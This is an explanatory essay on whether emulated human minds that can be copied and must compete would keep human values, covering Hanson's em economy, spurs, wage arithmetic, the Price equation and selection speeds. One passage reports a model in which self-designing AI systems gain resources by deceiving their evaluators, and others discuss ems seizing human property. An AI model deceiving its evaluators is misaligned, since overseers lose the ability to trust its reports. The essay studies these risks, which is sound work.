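# Would human psychology preserve human values among minds that can be copied and must compete?

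## Copyable human minds and the question they raise

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Whoever holds the file can copy it and run it at different speeds. Nobody has made an em, but economists and philosophers have argued about them since the 1990s, largely because ems are a hard test of the common hope that machines with human motives would keep the world fit for humans. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list a version of this hope among the reasons people give for the research, namely that an AI with a brain like ours might be easier to align with human values. An em is about as human as software could be. Yet several forecasts that assume ordinary human minds and cheap copying predict societies that do little but work, some of which would seem alien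 to us. If that reasoning holds for copies of real people, it should worry anyone who expects AI systems to stay decent because they learned from human text.

### What an emulation is

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning one brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), who used the older word "uploads" for such models, compared the job to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, provided she knows the language. The builders do need a good model of the small parts, such as brain cells and the connections between them, and of how each one changes state in response to the others.

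A system can behave like a person without being an em. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causal processes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up, whereas an em would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors showed that a system can produce realistic behavior without reproducing the processes that normally cause it. They connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though the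 wiring came from a worm. Today's AI systems get their human traits by imitation, so they are simulations in this sense, and it is an open question how well those traits hold up in situations that the training text never covered.

Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps of the nervous system only for small animals such as the nematode worm and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in the same detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Even for a fly, a wiring map is not an emulation, because it leaves out details such as the exact strength and delay of each connection. When a new map of a male fly's nervous system set off a craze for virtual flies that play video games, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly.

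Suppose the technology did work. An em would begin with the memories, temper and ambitions of the person scanned, but its circumstances would be very different. Human parents wait most of two decades for a child to grow up and then pay for its training, whereas a copied contract lawyer would know everything the original knows and could start work on a contract the same day. The original and the copy would be identical at the moment of copying, then grow apart as their experiences differed.

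An em's owner, or the em itself, can also save its state and restart from that point later. Hanson thought that backups would make those who could afford them nearly immortal, since a new computer could always load the latest save. Backups would also let somebody put the same mind through the same situation repeatedly, changing one detail each time, to find out what makes it a more profitable worker. Hanson did not recommend this, but he expected that somebody would do it if it worked. He doubted that it would be necessary, given how much people already vary.

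If an em saved a copy of itself an hour ago, deleting the original erases only the memories formed since then. Some people would dread that as death. Others, Hanson guessed, would mind it about as much as forgetting a party where they drank too much.

The same mind also runs faster on faster hardware. Hanson calculated that, with the molecular-scale computers he envisioned, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that runs at roughly 260 times the human rate on about 16 watts. Such an em would experience one day in our world as more than eight months.

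### Wages, selection and drift

Of these differences, copying affects the economy most. Hanson's example is an em who practises contract law. Suppose, using invented figures, that contract work pays $100 an hour and running the lawyer costs $5 an hour. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She doesn't particularly want company, but she thinks a copy earning $100 an hour would have a life worth living, so she agrees. The same reasoning applies to later copies, and each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the rate drops to $60 and then to $20. She may even agree to copies that start life in debt for their own hardware, as long as their expected pay covers the loan. Copying stops when the rate falls to the lowest at which some capable lawyer still thinks another copy is worth making. If that lawyer asks for very little, it stops near $5, the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware,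 energy and support an em needs to run.

A few such lawyers are enough to cause this, as long as there are too many of them to collude on keeping the rate up. All other contract lawyers, including biological ones, then face the new rate, whether or not they ever agreed to be copied.

In rich countries, wages have risen over the past two centuries even as the population grew. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why this history is a poor guide to an economy of copyable minds. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and the population grew slowly because children take years to raise and most people want only a few. Copying removes the delay. If even a minority of ems like making copies, they soon outnumber everyone else, so the others' reluctance no longer limits population growth.

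This last step is selection, the process by which minds that earn more or copy more come to make up a larger share of the population. Selection can change a society's character even if no individual changes. If ninety-nine of a hundred emulated lawyers refuse to make copies that would never have an evening off, and one does not object, then after enough rounds of copying nearly every lawyer will descend from that one. Almost no lawyers would then care about having evenings off, although none of the original hundred had changed their values. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values, because their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan.

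Value drift is a broader term. It means gradual change in what a mind, a lineage or a society cares about, whether or not anyone chose it. Selection produces drift in a society, but drift can also happen within a single mind, as when a person's priorities change between the ages of twenty and fifty. Bostrom points out that perfect copying does not prevent this. Even if engineers checked every copy against the original and nearly eliminated errors, the ems would still grow older, meet new ideas and perhaps add new mental abilities, any of which might change their aims. Unlike people, ems can undo drift by restarting from an old save, but the restarted mind loses any skills it had gained since then.

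These ideas developed over about two decades. Hanson's 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, already described the fall in wages and the evolution of values, and he was fairly cheerful about both. In 2004, Bostrom used similar premises to describe worlds in which competition has eliminated play, or even consciousness. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010) added the idea that copies of one person might sacrifice themselves for the group. He had presented the argument at an Oxford seminar that January as *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, so he was already applying it to AI as well as to ems. Hanson returned to the subject in 2016 with a book, *The Age of Em*. In an interview that year, MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he summarized its forecast as an economy of fast-multiplying ems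 whose wages barely cover the cost of existing.

### What it would mean for human values to survive

Among minds that can be copied and must compete, "human values survive" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about ems comes from people using different meanings.

It can mean that the workers keep a human psychology. They would still get tired, fall in love, hold grudges and take pride in a job, and a biological human who talked to one would find its personality familiar. This is the narrowest of the three meanings and the easiest for an em to satisfy, at least at first.

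A more demanding reading is that the workers' lives go well, which requires the workers to be conscious. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The patient's behaviour never changes, so consciousness either vanishes at one particular neuron, fades while the patient insists that all is normal, or stays. Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe and concludes that the finished upload would be conscious. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, and Chalmers admits that a world of uploads with no inner life is logically possible.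 He is much less sure whether the upload would be the same person as the original, but that matters little here, since a new person with the original's motives would compete in the same way.

An em must be conscious to have a good life, but consciousness doesn't settle whether an em who works nearly all the time for a subsistence wage has one. The em's own opinion is hard to use as evidence. Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied because she thinks such a life is worth living, and selection favours minds that think so. Their contentment might be real and still be weak evidence that we should want such a world.

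The remaining sense is whether biological humans keep their wealth and their say, and they could keep one without the other. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people could come out richer even as their wages fell, if they owned shares in the firms that lend to ems, and that those who decline to be copied would likely become a "rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom similarly distinguishes two ways a group can lose to its competitors. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep its numbers and perhaps its property while its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. Humans would lose their say first in politics, because one person, one vote cannot easily last when one voter can make a million copies of themselves. Hanson noted that it might need substantial modification.

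A world could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Ems might stay recognisably human and enjoy their work while biological humans lose all influence over events. Or biological humans might live comfortably forever on dividends from the labour of ems who enjoy nothing. We therefore need to consider separately what any evidence about copying and competition implies for the workers' psychology, the quality of their lives, and the position of biological humans.

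### The argument in steps

The case against relying on human motives concerns human-derived dispositions, meaning the motives, feelings and habits that a mind has because somebody copied it from a human or formed it on human behaviour. It goes like this:

1. The starting minds are human. Each em begins with the dispositions of the person behind the scan.
2. Copying is cheap and entry is free. Anyone who can pay for the hardware can run another copy, and no authority or cartel limits the number.
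3. Selection follows. The minds that earn more or copy more take over a growing share of the population, and pay falls towards subsistence.
4. The society that results is one that we would not call humane.
5. So human-derived dispositions alone are not enough to keep an economy humane, whether its workers are ems or AIs.

Somebody can accept every step of the argument that human psychology alone would not preserve human values and still expect a good future, because they think laws, taxes or treaties would preserve them instead. Bostrom leaves open whether unguided competition would end badly. If it would, he argues, only a singleton could keep evolution on a course we would like. A singleton is his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and he thinks one is possible.

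Premise 1 is true of ems by construction. It is much less certain for AI systems, which acquire human traits indirectly. Experiments in which language models compete against one another help show how far those traits persist when they become a disadvantage. Premise 2 is partly a question of economics, because it depends on what a copy costs and earns, and partly one of strategy, because minds that foresee the results of free entry might agree to end it.

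Most of the evidence concerns premise 3. Selection theory predicts how fast and in what direction populations change, and we can check it against real populations from evolution, human history and animal breeding. Loyalty among copies also matters, because selection favors different traits when a group competes as a unit.

Premise 4 draws on the economic forecast of the society in question and on arguments about whether leisure, love and consciousness are useful enough to persist under competition. It also contains a judgment that no forecast can settle. Hanson accepted something close to the first three premises in 1994 and concluded that everyone could do better by accepting uploads. Bostrom regards a future in which minds that love life for its own sake become a tiny minority as a disaster, even if none of them is ever harmed, because the resources they might have enjoyed go to something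 else.

The conclusion applies to AIs only if two conditions hold. Their economy must share the features that the argument about ems depends on, especially cheap copying and open competition. The dispositions that AIs learned from people must also hold up no better under pressure than those that ems are born with.

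## The economic forecast of a work-centred society of emulations

The most detailed forecast of an economy of copied minds is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which covers even cooling pipes, swear words and romance among emulations. Its wage argument is much the same as in his 1994 essay, but the book adds rough numbers and works out what sort of society the low wages would support, one in which nearly everybody works nearly all the time.

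Some of his predictions require people to change and others don't. Protecting human psychology might be enough to prevent twelve-hour workdays if ems work them only because somebody has altered their minds, but it would not be enough if ordinary people would do the same in the same circumstances.

### What Hanson assumes

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, then uses standard results from economics, physics and psychology to work out what their world would be like. Where theory doesn't settle a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one. In a passage that his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he wants to know what would happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". He therefore leaves out most of the laws and treaties that people might adopt to prevent such a world.

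The forecast depends mainly on the assumptions that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

He also assumes that brains stay poorly understood, so engineers can make only a limited set of small, useful changes to an em's mind, which he calls tweaks. For similar reasons, he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so demand for em labour would stay high for a long time.

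The assumption that ems will come before AI has held up worst. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which has not yet succeeded even with a fly's brain. Hanson has nevertheless kept presenting the scenario, most recently in a 2026 talk that the Foresight Institute recorded as *The Age of EM*. Whether ems will come before AI matters little if the aim is to learn what competition does to human minds.

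Hanson is modestly confident in his forecast. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. "Usefully inform" is a fairly low bar, since a forecast that is right about wages but wrong about marriage could still meet it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed more expertise on what would follow from cheap ems than on how likely the scenario is or how good it would be.

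### From cheap copies to low wages

Somebody will run another copy of a trained em as long as its work earns more than it costs to run, and each copy lowers pay, as with the contract lawyers in Hanson's earlier essay.

When Gizmodo asked Hanson where wages would stop, he gave a rule with three terms. For each type of job, the wage falls to

*hardware and running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete.*

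The cost of training hardly matters once an em has many copies. If training an accountant cost $1 million, to use an invented figure, a single em would have to earn back all of it, but 100,000 copies would need to earn back only $10 each. The last term, the extra an em can charge, is small because two competitors are enough to keep it low. Today, the second-best surgeon in a city doesn't have time to treat all of the best surgeon's patients. A second-best em can make enough copies to treat every patient, so the best em can charge extra only for the difference in quality.

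The size of that extra depends on how many people have been scanned. The best of five candidates may be far ahead of the next, but among a thousand, somebody else is probably close behind. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and supporting utilities.

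Most of today's wage premiums would then disappear. A skilled em is as easy to copy as an unskilled one, so skill would no longer be scarce. Hanson gives the example of lawyers, who cost more than janitors, so we now hire fewer of them than we otherwise would. Ems in a similar situation would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Wages would become more equal, and a larger fraction of the world's income would go to wages, although each worker would earn very little.

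Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, though on The Jim Rutt Show he spoke of the few hundred most productive humans. Ems would know each of these clans by a single name, such as John, and would discriminate against less common clans. In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson explains that the top few clans would probably increase their share over time, because they accumulate capital and learn which jobs they do best. He expects subsistence wages to fall along with the price of computing, so the number of ems would grow even faster than the economy.

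Caplan finds that growth the hardest part of the book to believe. Hanson's working estimate is that the economy would double every month, because factories could reproduce themselves in weeks if they could also make labour. In his main review on Econlib, Caplan objects that zoning, natural resources and any task that ems do badly would slow growth down. Caplan may well be right, but the wage argument doesn't depend on the growth rate. If hardware is scarce, ems bid up its rent, and their pay still only just covers it.

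Slow growth would matter more to biological workers, who could keep their jobs as long as running an em cost more than hiring a person. In Hanson's earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines raise human wages at first, while they do only the jobs that suit them best, and lower wages later as they take over the rest.

### How close to subsistence?

"Within a factor of four" is a wide range. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. He thought Hanson was hinting at 50%, and he worried that short summaries of the book would omit this distinction. In an unsigned reply below the review, someone who appears to be Hanson conceded that the book should have been clearer and guessed that 10% is typical.

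A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that ems would have no margin between their wages and their running costs. Whenever a computer became available, its owner would rent it to the highest bidder. Many ems would rather hand over everything they earn than not run, so an em that tried to keep even one cent would lose its place to a copy of itself. The reply, which again seems to be Hanson's, was that clans would forbid their members to bid this way. A clan pays to train its members and find them customers, and takes a share of their wages in return. If it let them work for only their running costs, it would never recover the money and would go bankrupt.

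The reader replied that contracts need enforcement, and that a copy facing deletion has little to lose by breaking one. The dispute seems to depend on computer security. A copy that escapes and undercuts its clan benefits from training that someone else paid for. If clans can prevent this, wages will stay high enough to cover fixed costs such as training. If they can't, wages could fall to the cost of hardware, at least until the stolen skills go out of date. Hanson expects wages to cover the fixed costs, because he thinks ems would have many ways to prevent mind theft.

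### The length of the working day

The following illustration is not Hanson's. Suppose an em pays to run 24 hours a day, including when it rests or sleeps, and earns *k* times the hourly running cost for each hour it works. To break even, it must work 24/*k* hours a day. If *k* is 4, it works six hours and has a better life than most people in history. If *k* is 2, it works twelve hours, and if *k* is 1.5, it works sixteen, which leaves time only for sleep. Running faster would not help, because Hanson expects the cost of running to rise in proportion to speed, so an hour of experience costs the same at any speed.

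This calculation may also reconcile some of the estimates. The reader who thought wages should fall to the cost of hardware understood the book to put them at about double that cost, not 10% above subsistence. But an em that works twelve hours a day at 2.2 times its hourly running cost earns enough to pay for 26.4 hours of running. It needs 24, so its income is 10% above subsistence.

The value of *k* depends on how many hours ems work. An em who works six hours a day costs as much to keep as one who works twelve. If the longer day yields nearly twice as much, the twelve-hour em can undercut the other on every piece of work. Eighteen hours would probably be worse than twelve, because tired people get less done. Competition therefore pushes ems towards the hours at which a person produces most in total, and hourly pay adjusts until those hours just cover the bills. In the book, Hanson guesses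 perhaps twelve hours a day. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, which includes draft text for the revised edition, he supposes that output peaks at 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day, which gives a *k* of 2.4.

He then calculates how much leisure an em could take beyond the breaks that keep it productive. If the candidates are all ten billion people on Earth, and productivity varies as wages do now, the best person at a task is just over 3% more productive than the second best. Even under the harshest competition, that lead would let the best clan take about 20 minutes of extra leisure a day. This rises to an hour if the gaps between top clans are more like those between the world's richest people, each of whom has been about 10% richer than the next. If the two best clans agree not to undercut each other, the best gets 30 minutes and the second best gets 10. These figures apply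 to typical ems, since almost every working em would belong to the best clan for its job. Hanson agreed with a reader, however, that a clan might spend the surplus on something other than its workers' free time.

Spurs, which are copies made for a short task and then ended or retired, change this calculation a great deal. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose patients need no follow-up the next day. The surgeon sleeps for one night, and the hospital saves that rested state. Whenever the working copy gets tired, the hospital ends it after the current operation and starts a fresh one from the save, so it never has to pay for another night's sleep.

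The em who works twelve hours a day needs a *k* of 2. If it makes one spur each morning, which also works for twelve hours and then ends, the pair pay for 36 hours of running and work for 24, so they break even at a *k* of 1.5. With nine spurs, they pay for 132 hours and work for 120, so *k* is 1.1. As the number of spurs grows, *k* approaches 1 and the cost of labour falls towards half. Starting from an eight-hour day, the saving would approach a factor of three. Hanson estimates that spurs save a factor of two or three.

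Once some clans make spurs, the others have to follow. An em who refuses must charge more than its competitors, because its wages also have to pay for its sleep and leisure. The main exceptions are jobs in which workers improve by remembering previous days, because what a spur learns is usually lost. Hanson still expects spurs to do most em work, many of them in tasks that take about an hour.

Spurs could also buy leisure. Alexander imagines an em who is on holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, do the work. If each spur works for twelve hours, they can fund the holiday by earning 0.2% more than they cost to run. Every spur remembers a life of constant holidays and starts the day in a good mood. But only 24 of the 12,024 hours the group lives through each day are holiday. Whether these lives go well depends a lot on whether we judge them by what the workers remember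 or by what they are doing.

### The society that results

Hanson expects ems to be workaholics, though fairly contented ones. He expects them to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and extraverted, and less neurotic than we are, because the most productive people today tend to have these traits. They would tend to be married and religious, and would get up early. Most would have a subjective age of 50 or more, because he expects productivity to peak at about that age.

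Hanson expects emulations to have values closer to those of farmers a few centuries ago than to those of people in rich countries now. They would care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, travel, leisure and variety, though their attitudes to sex would stay relaxed. He bases this on a theory that people drift towards farmers' values when they are poor. He also expects more ritual, perhaps including group singing, and more swearing and teasing in teams under pressure.

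And they would be at ease with ending spurs, which they would regard as choosing not to remember an hour's work.

Poverty would be much more comfortable than it has been for people with bodies. Ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death. They would spend their free time in spectacularly beautiful virtual surroundings, and most would work in pleasant virtual offices, since a nice room costs almost nothing to simulate. Hanson had already argued in 1994 that competition would not make uploads as poor as possible, because it would remove only the comforts that cost more than they add to a worker's output.

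Retirement would be cheap too, because a retired em can run very slowly. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100. An em with $10 in savings and a 1% return has ten cents a year to spend, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. It would experience about one week every twenty years. The danger is that something goes wrong in the outside world before it has lived through many weeks.

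Caplan asked why an em's owner would not use the threat of hunger or pain to get more work out of it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that such threats seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that pain is not what motivates the few hundred most productive people alive, who are our best guide to ems. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, built a bomb quickly. He added that the owner of a much-copied worker would know exactly how much it can produce, and could set quotas that it would rarely miss.

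Hanson also argues that slavery would bring owners little profit, because an em's wage would barely cover its hardware. But an owner might still gain if threats made a slave more productive than a free em. How comfortable ems are may therefore depend on whether the law lets them quit, which Hanson's economics does not settle.

Biological humans would live on the margins of em society, still growing rich on their investments as in the 1994 essay. Caplan thinks "marginalized" is an odd word for people who would be fabulously rich and, as shareholders, ultimately in charge. He also thinks they would be in danger. Ems would live through millennia in a single human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he estimates that the chance of a seizure in any human year would be around 40%. Hanson did not dispute the calculation, but replied that a comfortable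 retirement for humans was "a reasonable hope" and that he could say little about what happens after the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two.

### Which predictions need people to change?

Hanson and Caplan agree that the forecast rests on a search for the most productive combination of people to scan, tweaks and training to apply, and work habits to use, as Hanson puts it in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. This suggests three ways the em world could come to differ from ours: the choice of whom to copy, the modification of minds, and ordinary people adapting their habits to new conditions. Hanson doesn't sort his predictions this way, and some have more than one cause.

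| Prediction | Main cause | Why Hanson expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic champions | Choice of whom to copy | One excellent worker can fill every opening |
| More conscientious, agreeable and calm workers | Choice of whom to copy, and at what age | These traits go with productivity, and people tend to gain them as they get older |
| More marriage | Choice of whom to copy | Married people are more productive |
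| More religion | Choice of whom to copy, and adaptation | Religious people are more productive, and poverty favours traditional values |
| Days of ten or twelve hours | Adaptation, with some help from choice | Pay per hour is low, and people have worked such hours before |
| Ease with being ended | Choice of whom to copy, then adaptation | People who refuse to make spurs cost more to employ |
| Farmers' values | Adaptation | People return to them when they are poor |
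| Less interest in art, sex or parenting | Modification | Weakening an inclination is easier than removing an ability |

Modification plays the smallest part in the forecast, but only because Hanson assumes that few tweaks are possible. He thinks the brain's design is so complex that ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. McCluskey, who reports that Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double IQ, found Hanson's reasons for expecting little effect somewhat plausible but predicted that few sceptics would accept them. The incentive to find tweaks would be strong. One reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that anyone who made a single em 10% cheaper to run could license it to a whole industry. Critics who think useful tweaks would be easy to find expect ems to become much less human than Hanson does.

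The choice of whom to copy could make the population very unusual, and how fast is a question for the mathematics of selection. Caplan expects this to invalidate the forecast, because employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He judged 23 quotations from Hanson's book to be about 80% wrong, mostly because he thought the premises about motivation implausible. Hanson set aside four of the quotations as misreadings or quibbles and counted 63% wrong by Caplan's standards, or 31% if he also removed the objections that rest on ems being robot-like. He had read dozens of productivity studies without finding one in which robot-like people did best, and he asked Caplan to cite some. Hanson has the better evidence, although all of it comes from jobs that people can leave.

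Adaptation explains most of the long hours, and it requires neither unusual nor altered people. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Nobody had selected these men for a love of work or edited their brains, and they had the same psychology as their great-grandchildren, who work far less. Hanson also looked for living examples, asking readers in a post on Overcoming Bias who had worked 80 hours a week for a year or more which parts of their lives had suffered most. Copies of almost anyone, facing em wages, would probably work most of their waking hours, and they could do so while keeping all of their human motives, including the desire for time off.

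Spurs have no such precedent. Nobody has ever had to get used to stopping for good at the end of an afternoon, so the prediction that ems will accept it depends much more on who is copied. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in the magazine *Reason*, calls this a potentially huge source of conflict, since every spur would be a fully aware copy of a person. Hanson's prediction requires only enough people who would accept it and are also among the best in the world at their jobs. If few people have both qualities, fewer clans can compete for each job, the best clan has a bigger lead over the next, and wages stay further above subsistence than he predicts.

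## How fast copying changes a population, and in which direction

Suppose one person in a million could work as a spur without distress and do the job as well as anyone. Such people might remain rare or come to supply nearly the whole workforce, depending on how many copies of them employers run and for how long. An employer who copies someone for their output also copies the rest of their character, including their temper and their attitude to strangers, so those traits spread too. Evolutionary biologists use algebra to track changes like these.

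### The Price equation

George Price had worked on the Manhattan Project and on mainframe computers at IBM before he turned to evolutionary theory and, in 1970, published the equation that now bears his name. Applied to ems, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The trait z is anything about an em that we can express as a number, such as the hours of leisure it wants each day, and Δz̄ is the change in the average z from one round of copying to the next. Each em's w is the number of ems that come from it in that round, including the original if it is still running, and w̄ is the average w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if ems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. Δz is the difference in z between an em and its copies by the end of the round, and E is the average over all the ems at the start.

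The average can therefore change for two reasons. Employers may copy ems with more of the trait more or less often than the others, and the covariance measures that effect. The ems may also change during their lives through learning, training or editing. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these two parts selection and transmission. He leaves out w̄ because he measures each w relative to the average w.

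Suppose four emulated lawyers want 4, 3, 2 and 1 hours of leisure a day, an average of 2.5. After a round of copying, there is one em each from the first two lawyers, two from the third and four from the fourth. The eight ems want an average of 1.875 hours. Nobody has changed their mind, so selection accounts for the whole drop of 0.625 hours. If the employer also trains the fourth lawyer's copies to want half an hour less, the average falls by another quarter of an hour, because they make up half of the population. The same training given to the first lawyer would have lowered it by less than four minutes. If a spur ends without anyone saving its state, what it learned makes no difference, because it leaves no descendants.

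Because the equation follows from definitions, nobody can refute it, and we can't forecast anything from it alone. Gardner recalls critics who compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He answers that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. A forecast also requires a reason why some ems leave more copies than others, which here is the wage competition that Hanson describes.

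The equation also works without exact copying. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, points out that it requires only some similarity between one version and the next. It therefore covers AI systems whose developers build each model by modifying an earlier one or training on its output.

Exact copying does make selection far more effective, though. If two parents are both two standard deviations above average in some ability, and half of the variation in that ability comes from genes whose effects simply add up, their children will average one standard deviation above the mean. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The rest of the parents' advantage came from schooling, practice, luck and particular combinations of genes, which children don't inherit. Biologists call this regression to the mean. In the Price equation,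 it appears as a negative transmission term that cancels half of what selection achieved.

If an em is two standard deviations above average, so are all its copies. They inherit its schooling and practice too, including whatever it learned last week. An employer who picks an em after one lucky year will still be disappointed, because its copies will perform at its usual level. But the copies won't fall back towards the population average, however many rounds of copying follow.

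### How fast a rare kind of mind spreads

Suppose that for every ten copies employers run of any other em, they run eleven of each em who can tolerate life as a spur. Each round of copying then multiplies the ratio of tolerant ems to all others by 1.1. If that ratio starts at one in a million, it has to grow about a millionfold before the tolerant ems make up half of the population. This takes about 145 rounds, or about five months at one round a day. They would make up less than 1% of all ems for the first 97 days, so most of the others would have little reason to notice them for two-thirds of that time. Within about 48 days of reaching half, they would make up 99%.

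The table shows how the time depends on the size of the advantage. The last column gives the time for an organism with a 25-year generation, such as a human.

| Copying advantage | Rounds from one in a million to half | At one round a day | At one round per human generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 | 3.8 years | about 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | about 5 months | about 3,600 years |
| 100% | 20 | under 3 weeks | about 500 years |

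How rare the variant is at the start matters much less. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that when the better-adapted kind is rare in a population facing a new environment, the expected wait grows with the logarithm of its rarity, divided by its growth advantage. Because logarithms grow slowly, starting at one in a billion would add only 72 rounds to the 145 in the example with a 10% advantage.

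Employers could select among ems daily even if the economy doubles only once a month, as Hanson expects. A variant's share of the population depends on turnover, so it can change even when the total number of ems does not grow. If employers end most working copies each evening and load fresh ones the next morning, they choose every day which ems to run.

The shakier assumption is that the advantage lasts for all 145 rounds. A brilliant contract lawyer loses her advantage as her copies fill the market for contracts. A willingness to be a spur would probably keep its advantage longer, because it is useful in nearly every job. That advantage might also be much larger than 10%, because spurs would cut labour costs so much. Chance matters only while the variant's numbers are small. If it starts as a single em, and the number of copies each em leaves varies at random around an average of 1.1, its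 line has only about an 18% chance of lasting. If it starts as a thousand ems, it is practically certain to survive unless somebody sets out to stop it.

### Which way the population moves

Employers who choose minds for their output also shift every other trait correlated with output. Suppose they choose the 1,000 most productive people out of 8 billion, matching the number of clans that Hanson expects to earn most of the wages. If productivity is normally distributed, these people average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. In the draft text on Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the best of 10 billion people at about 6.4 standard deviations, and estimates from today's wages that this person is four or five times as productive as the median worker. On the same scale, the top 1,000 would average between three and four times the median.

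If a humane trait, such as kindness to strangers, has a correlation of −0.2 with productivity, its expected shift is −0.2 times 5.3, or about one standard deviation downward. The typical chosen em is then less kind than about 86% of people today. If the correlation is +0.2, the average rises by the same amount and the typical chosen em is kinder than about 86%. Individuals would still vary almost as much as they do now, so even in the negative case, about 140 of the 1,000 would be kinder than today's average person.

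A correlation of 0.2 is weak. Differences in productivity account for only 4% of the variation in kindness, and hardly anyone in an office would notice the relationship. It matters here only because the employers select so strictly, and it would still matter if they were much less strict. If only 8 million people agreed to a scan, the 1,000 most productive would still average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

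All 8 billion candidates and all 1,000 winners are human, whichever sign the correlation has, so the minds' human origin can't determine which way the population moves. This fits Price's result, which Gardner explains, that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating copies to the trait, even when the real relationship is curved. Because the variance affects only the speed of the change, the slope sets its direction.

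The direction of change also depends on what gets a mind copied, which may not be the quality employers want. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one receives. If deceiving its evaluators wins a system more resources than its ability alone would, evolution increases both ability and deception. Ems who could make their work look better than it was in performance reviews would spread in the same way. Harris suggests allocating resources by an objective test of performance, which might be easier in some em jobs than others. A customer can check whether a program runs, but it is much harder to tell whether a therapist has helped.

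### What personality research has measured

Researchers have often measured how personality correlates with pay, usually with questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits. The trait closest to what we would call humane is agreeableness, which covers friendliness, warmth and sensitivity towards others. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) combines the results of 63 articles. The table gives the average correlations and, in the last column, what each would imply about the 1,000 most productive people if earnings measured productivity perfectly.

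| Trait | Correlation with earnings | Implied shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.017 | +0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.025 | +0.13 |
| Extraversion | +0.021 | +0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.035 | −0.19 |
| Neuroticism | −0.033 | −0.18 |

These shifts are small. The shift for agreeableness would leave the average chosen em less agreeable than about 57% of people today, compared with 86% in the invented example. Vella (2024), in *The relationship between the Big Five personality traits and earnings*, found that each additional standard deviation of agreeableness goes with about 1.7% lower earnings, or 0.8% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. Alderotti and colleagues thought this bias made little difference, so the two reviews disagree about how exaggerated even these small numbers are.

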